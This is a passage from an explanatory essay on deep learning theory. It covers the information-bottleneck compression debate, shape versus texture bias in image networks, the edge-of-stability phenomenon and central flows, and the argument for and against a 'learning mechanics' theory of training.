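Defenders of the theory replied that ReLU networks can compress too. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, Chelombiev and colleagues (2019) adjusted the bins to the activations at each stage of training and found compression in some networks with unbounded activation functions. According to *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Renyi's Entropy* (2019), Chelombiev and colleagues found compression with every activation function they tried when training penalised large weights. Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), lists further examples, including a convolutional ReLU network, but notes that compression does not always happen and depends on the starting weights.

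These replies show that Saxe and colleagues' ReLU result does not hold for every network, but they do not restore the original theory, which requires compression to occur in networks generally and to make them generalise well. In a later experiment on handwritten digits, *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) found no clear large-scale compression phase after the network had fitted the data. The first compression it found came while the error was falling fastest.

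The plots may still have recorded how tightly each layer's representations cluster. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) cites work by Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues, who showed that binned estimates can track this clustering. Clustering is useful to know about, but researchers can measure it directly from the distances between representations, without calling it a loss of information.

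### Shape and texture

Synthesised images of what units respond to, such as curves, eyes and car fronts, fit the idea that image networks recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. These images show what can activate a unit, but they don't show which cues determine the network's answer.

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (CNNs are convolutional networks). They transferred the style of one image to another to make pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. When their answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time and the network ResNet-50 about 22%. The network's texture bias came largely from its training data. The same architecture chose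 the shape about 81% of the time after training on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, which makes texture an unreliable cue.

The experiment measures which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, not how much it depends on each. For example, a network might recognise 80% of objects from shape alone and 85% from texture alone, yet follow texture in every conflict. Its shape score would be 0%, even though it can use shape almost as well as texture.

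In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore suppressed shape, texture or colour in a controlled way, instead of setting these cues against each other, and measured the effect on people's and networks' performance. They concluded that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. This reliance was much weaker with more modern architectures and training methods. It also varied by field, as models for ordinary photographs relied most on shape, medical models relied most on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture.

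Both studies' measurements can be correct, since a network can lose more accuracy without shape than without texture and still follow texture when the two conflict. As with ablation, the newer method's result may depend on how one removes a cue. The border between texture and local shape also depends partly on how they are defined. A patch of fur is texture and an ear is a shape, but a row of scales could count as either.

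Neither study fully supports the original idea. A network that relies on local shape may recognise an ear and a paw even when they are in the wrong places, so curve detectors are not evidence that the network combines such parts into a representation of a whole cat.

### The edge of stability

Some plots have led to theories that make much more precise predictions. Training by gradient descent moves the weights a small step at a time in the direction that most reduces the loss, and the step size η sets how far. The simplest case is a single weight x with a loss shaped like a bowl:

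L(x) = ½sx²

Here s is the curvature, which is large if the bowl is steep. The gradient is sx, so each step gives

x ← x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

The weight x approaches the minimum at 0 only if 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1. For a positive curvature s, this means s must be less than 2/η, which is 200 when the step size η is 0.01. With a curvature of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps from side to side but gets closer to the minimum. At exactly 200, it jumps between the same two points forever. At 210, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start.

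A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and its sharpness is the largest of them. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues plotted the sharpness of networks trained on all their examples at every step (full-batch training). It rose until it reached about 2/η, the stability threshold, and then stayed there or just above. When the researchers changed the step size, the plateau moved to the new value of 2/η. They called this regime the edge of stability. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the plots for three architectures on CIFAR-10.

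On a bowl with fixed curvature, training above the threshold would fail. Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why it does not fail in a network, where the curvature itself changes as the weights move. A loss with two weights shows the mechanism:

L(x, y) = ½yx²

The curvature along x is y. The gradient with respect to y is ½x², so with a step size of 0.01 each step lowers y by 0.005x². When y is above 200, x jumps back and forth across zero by larger and larger amounts. While x is 0.1, each step hardly changes y, but once x reaches 10, each step lowers y by 0.5. The curvature soon falls below 200, and the jumps shrink.

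### Predicting the path of training

In a real network something also keeps pushing the sharpness up. Suppose it adds 0.02 to y at every step. The two effects balance when 0.005x² averages 0.02, so x² must average 4. We can therefore predict the typical size of the jumps without following each one.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) applies this kind of averaging to whole networks. It describes training as a smooth path, called a central flow, with oscillations around it. This path follows the gradient of the loss but also avoids regions of high curvature. According to Simon and colleagues, who include Cohen, its predictions of how the weights move closely match experiments on realistic networks and for several training methods. This match is strong evidence for the theory because a prediction of the whole path could go wrong in many more ways than a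 prediction that the sharpness will level off.

Researchers have since proposed other smooth models of the same regime, such as *Edge Flow* (2026). *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) brings several of them together.

The theory does not yet explain why the sharpness rises. Mathematicians have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, which have several layers and no activation functions, but there is no quantitative explanation for realistic networks. The central flow applies only to full-batch training. Most networks are trained on random batches, for which similar descriptions exist only in more specialised settings. It is also unclear how avoiding high curvature affects the features a network learns, or why it sometimes improves accuracy on new data.

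### The case for a scientific theory of deep learning

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call learning mechanics. Like mechanics in physics, it would describe how a system changes over time, here the weights and representations of a network during training. It would predict averages and totals rather than the change in each weight, as the gas laws predict pressure without tracking each molecule.

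They give five kinds of evidence: simplified networks with exact solutions, useful results about infinitely large networks, simple laws such as the edge of stability, a better understanding of training settings, and patterns that recur across many different networks.

The work on infinitely wide networks shows that one setting can determine whether hidden representations change during training. As a network gets wider, its designer has to scale down the output of the last layer. If the designer divides it by the square root of the width, the network still learns the task but its hidden representations barely change, so maps of a hidden layer before and after training would look almost the same, whatever the network had learned. If the designer divides it by the width, the representations adapt to the data.

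This work also helps with choosing step sizes. In ordinary transformers, the best step size gets smaller as the network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at every size. A method called maximal update parameterisation rescales the weights and step sizes so that the best setting stays nearly the same across widths. Engineers can then find it on a small model and use it for a large one.

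Simon and colleagues expect the theory to complement research on how trained networks work internally. The theory could establish when common assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features are directions, and explain how circuits form. Findings from this research, such as the waves in networks trained on modular addition, give theorists specific results to explain.

### What the critics answer

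*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts that there may well be some theory but doubts that it will be as broad or useful as the reviewed paper's title suggests. Its main complaint is that the research has mostly explained results already known from experiments. It accepts the rules for scaling training settings as an exception, but adds that people could also find them by trial and error or from toy models. Engineers who train language models told the reviewer that the theory had not been useful to them.

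Another objection in the review is that learning mechanics is not meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely agree, since they compare their theory to physics and the study of circuits to biology. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether such a theory should be called a theory of deep learning. The complaint about known results is stronger, although it applies less well to the central flow, which predicts the path of training in detail.

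A reader of the review suggested instead that if sophisticated theories of training have so much trouble explaining large language models, the missing part may be a theory of the data. The random-label experiment gives this some support, because whether the same network and training method generalised depended only on the labels. But the reviewer replied that the training method matters too, since data alone do not determine what a learner will conclude about new cases. Simon and colleagues also think both are necessary.

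Some critics have softened their views. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 essay, describes how the random-label experiment ended many researchers' hopes for classical guarantees. In a later comment, its author said they had become slightly more positive after reading more of the work on infinitely wide networks.

Simon and colleagues propose a test that their theory cannot yet pass, which is to predict how quickly loss falls as models are scaled up. The loss of large models falls as a power of their size, the amount of data and the computation used for training, so it forms a straight line on logarithmic axes. Researchers can measure the slope by training a series of models, but no theory can reliably predict it beforehand for realistic networks.
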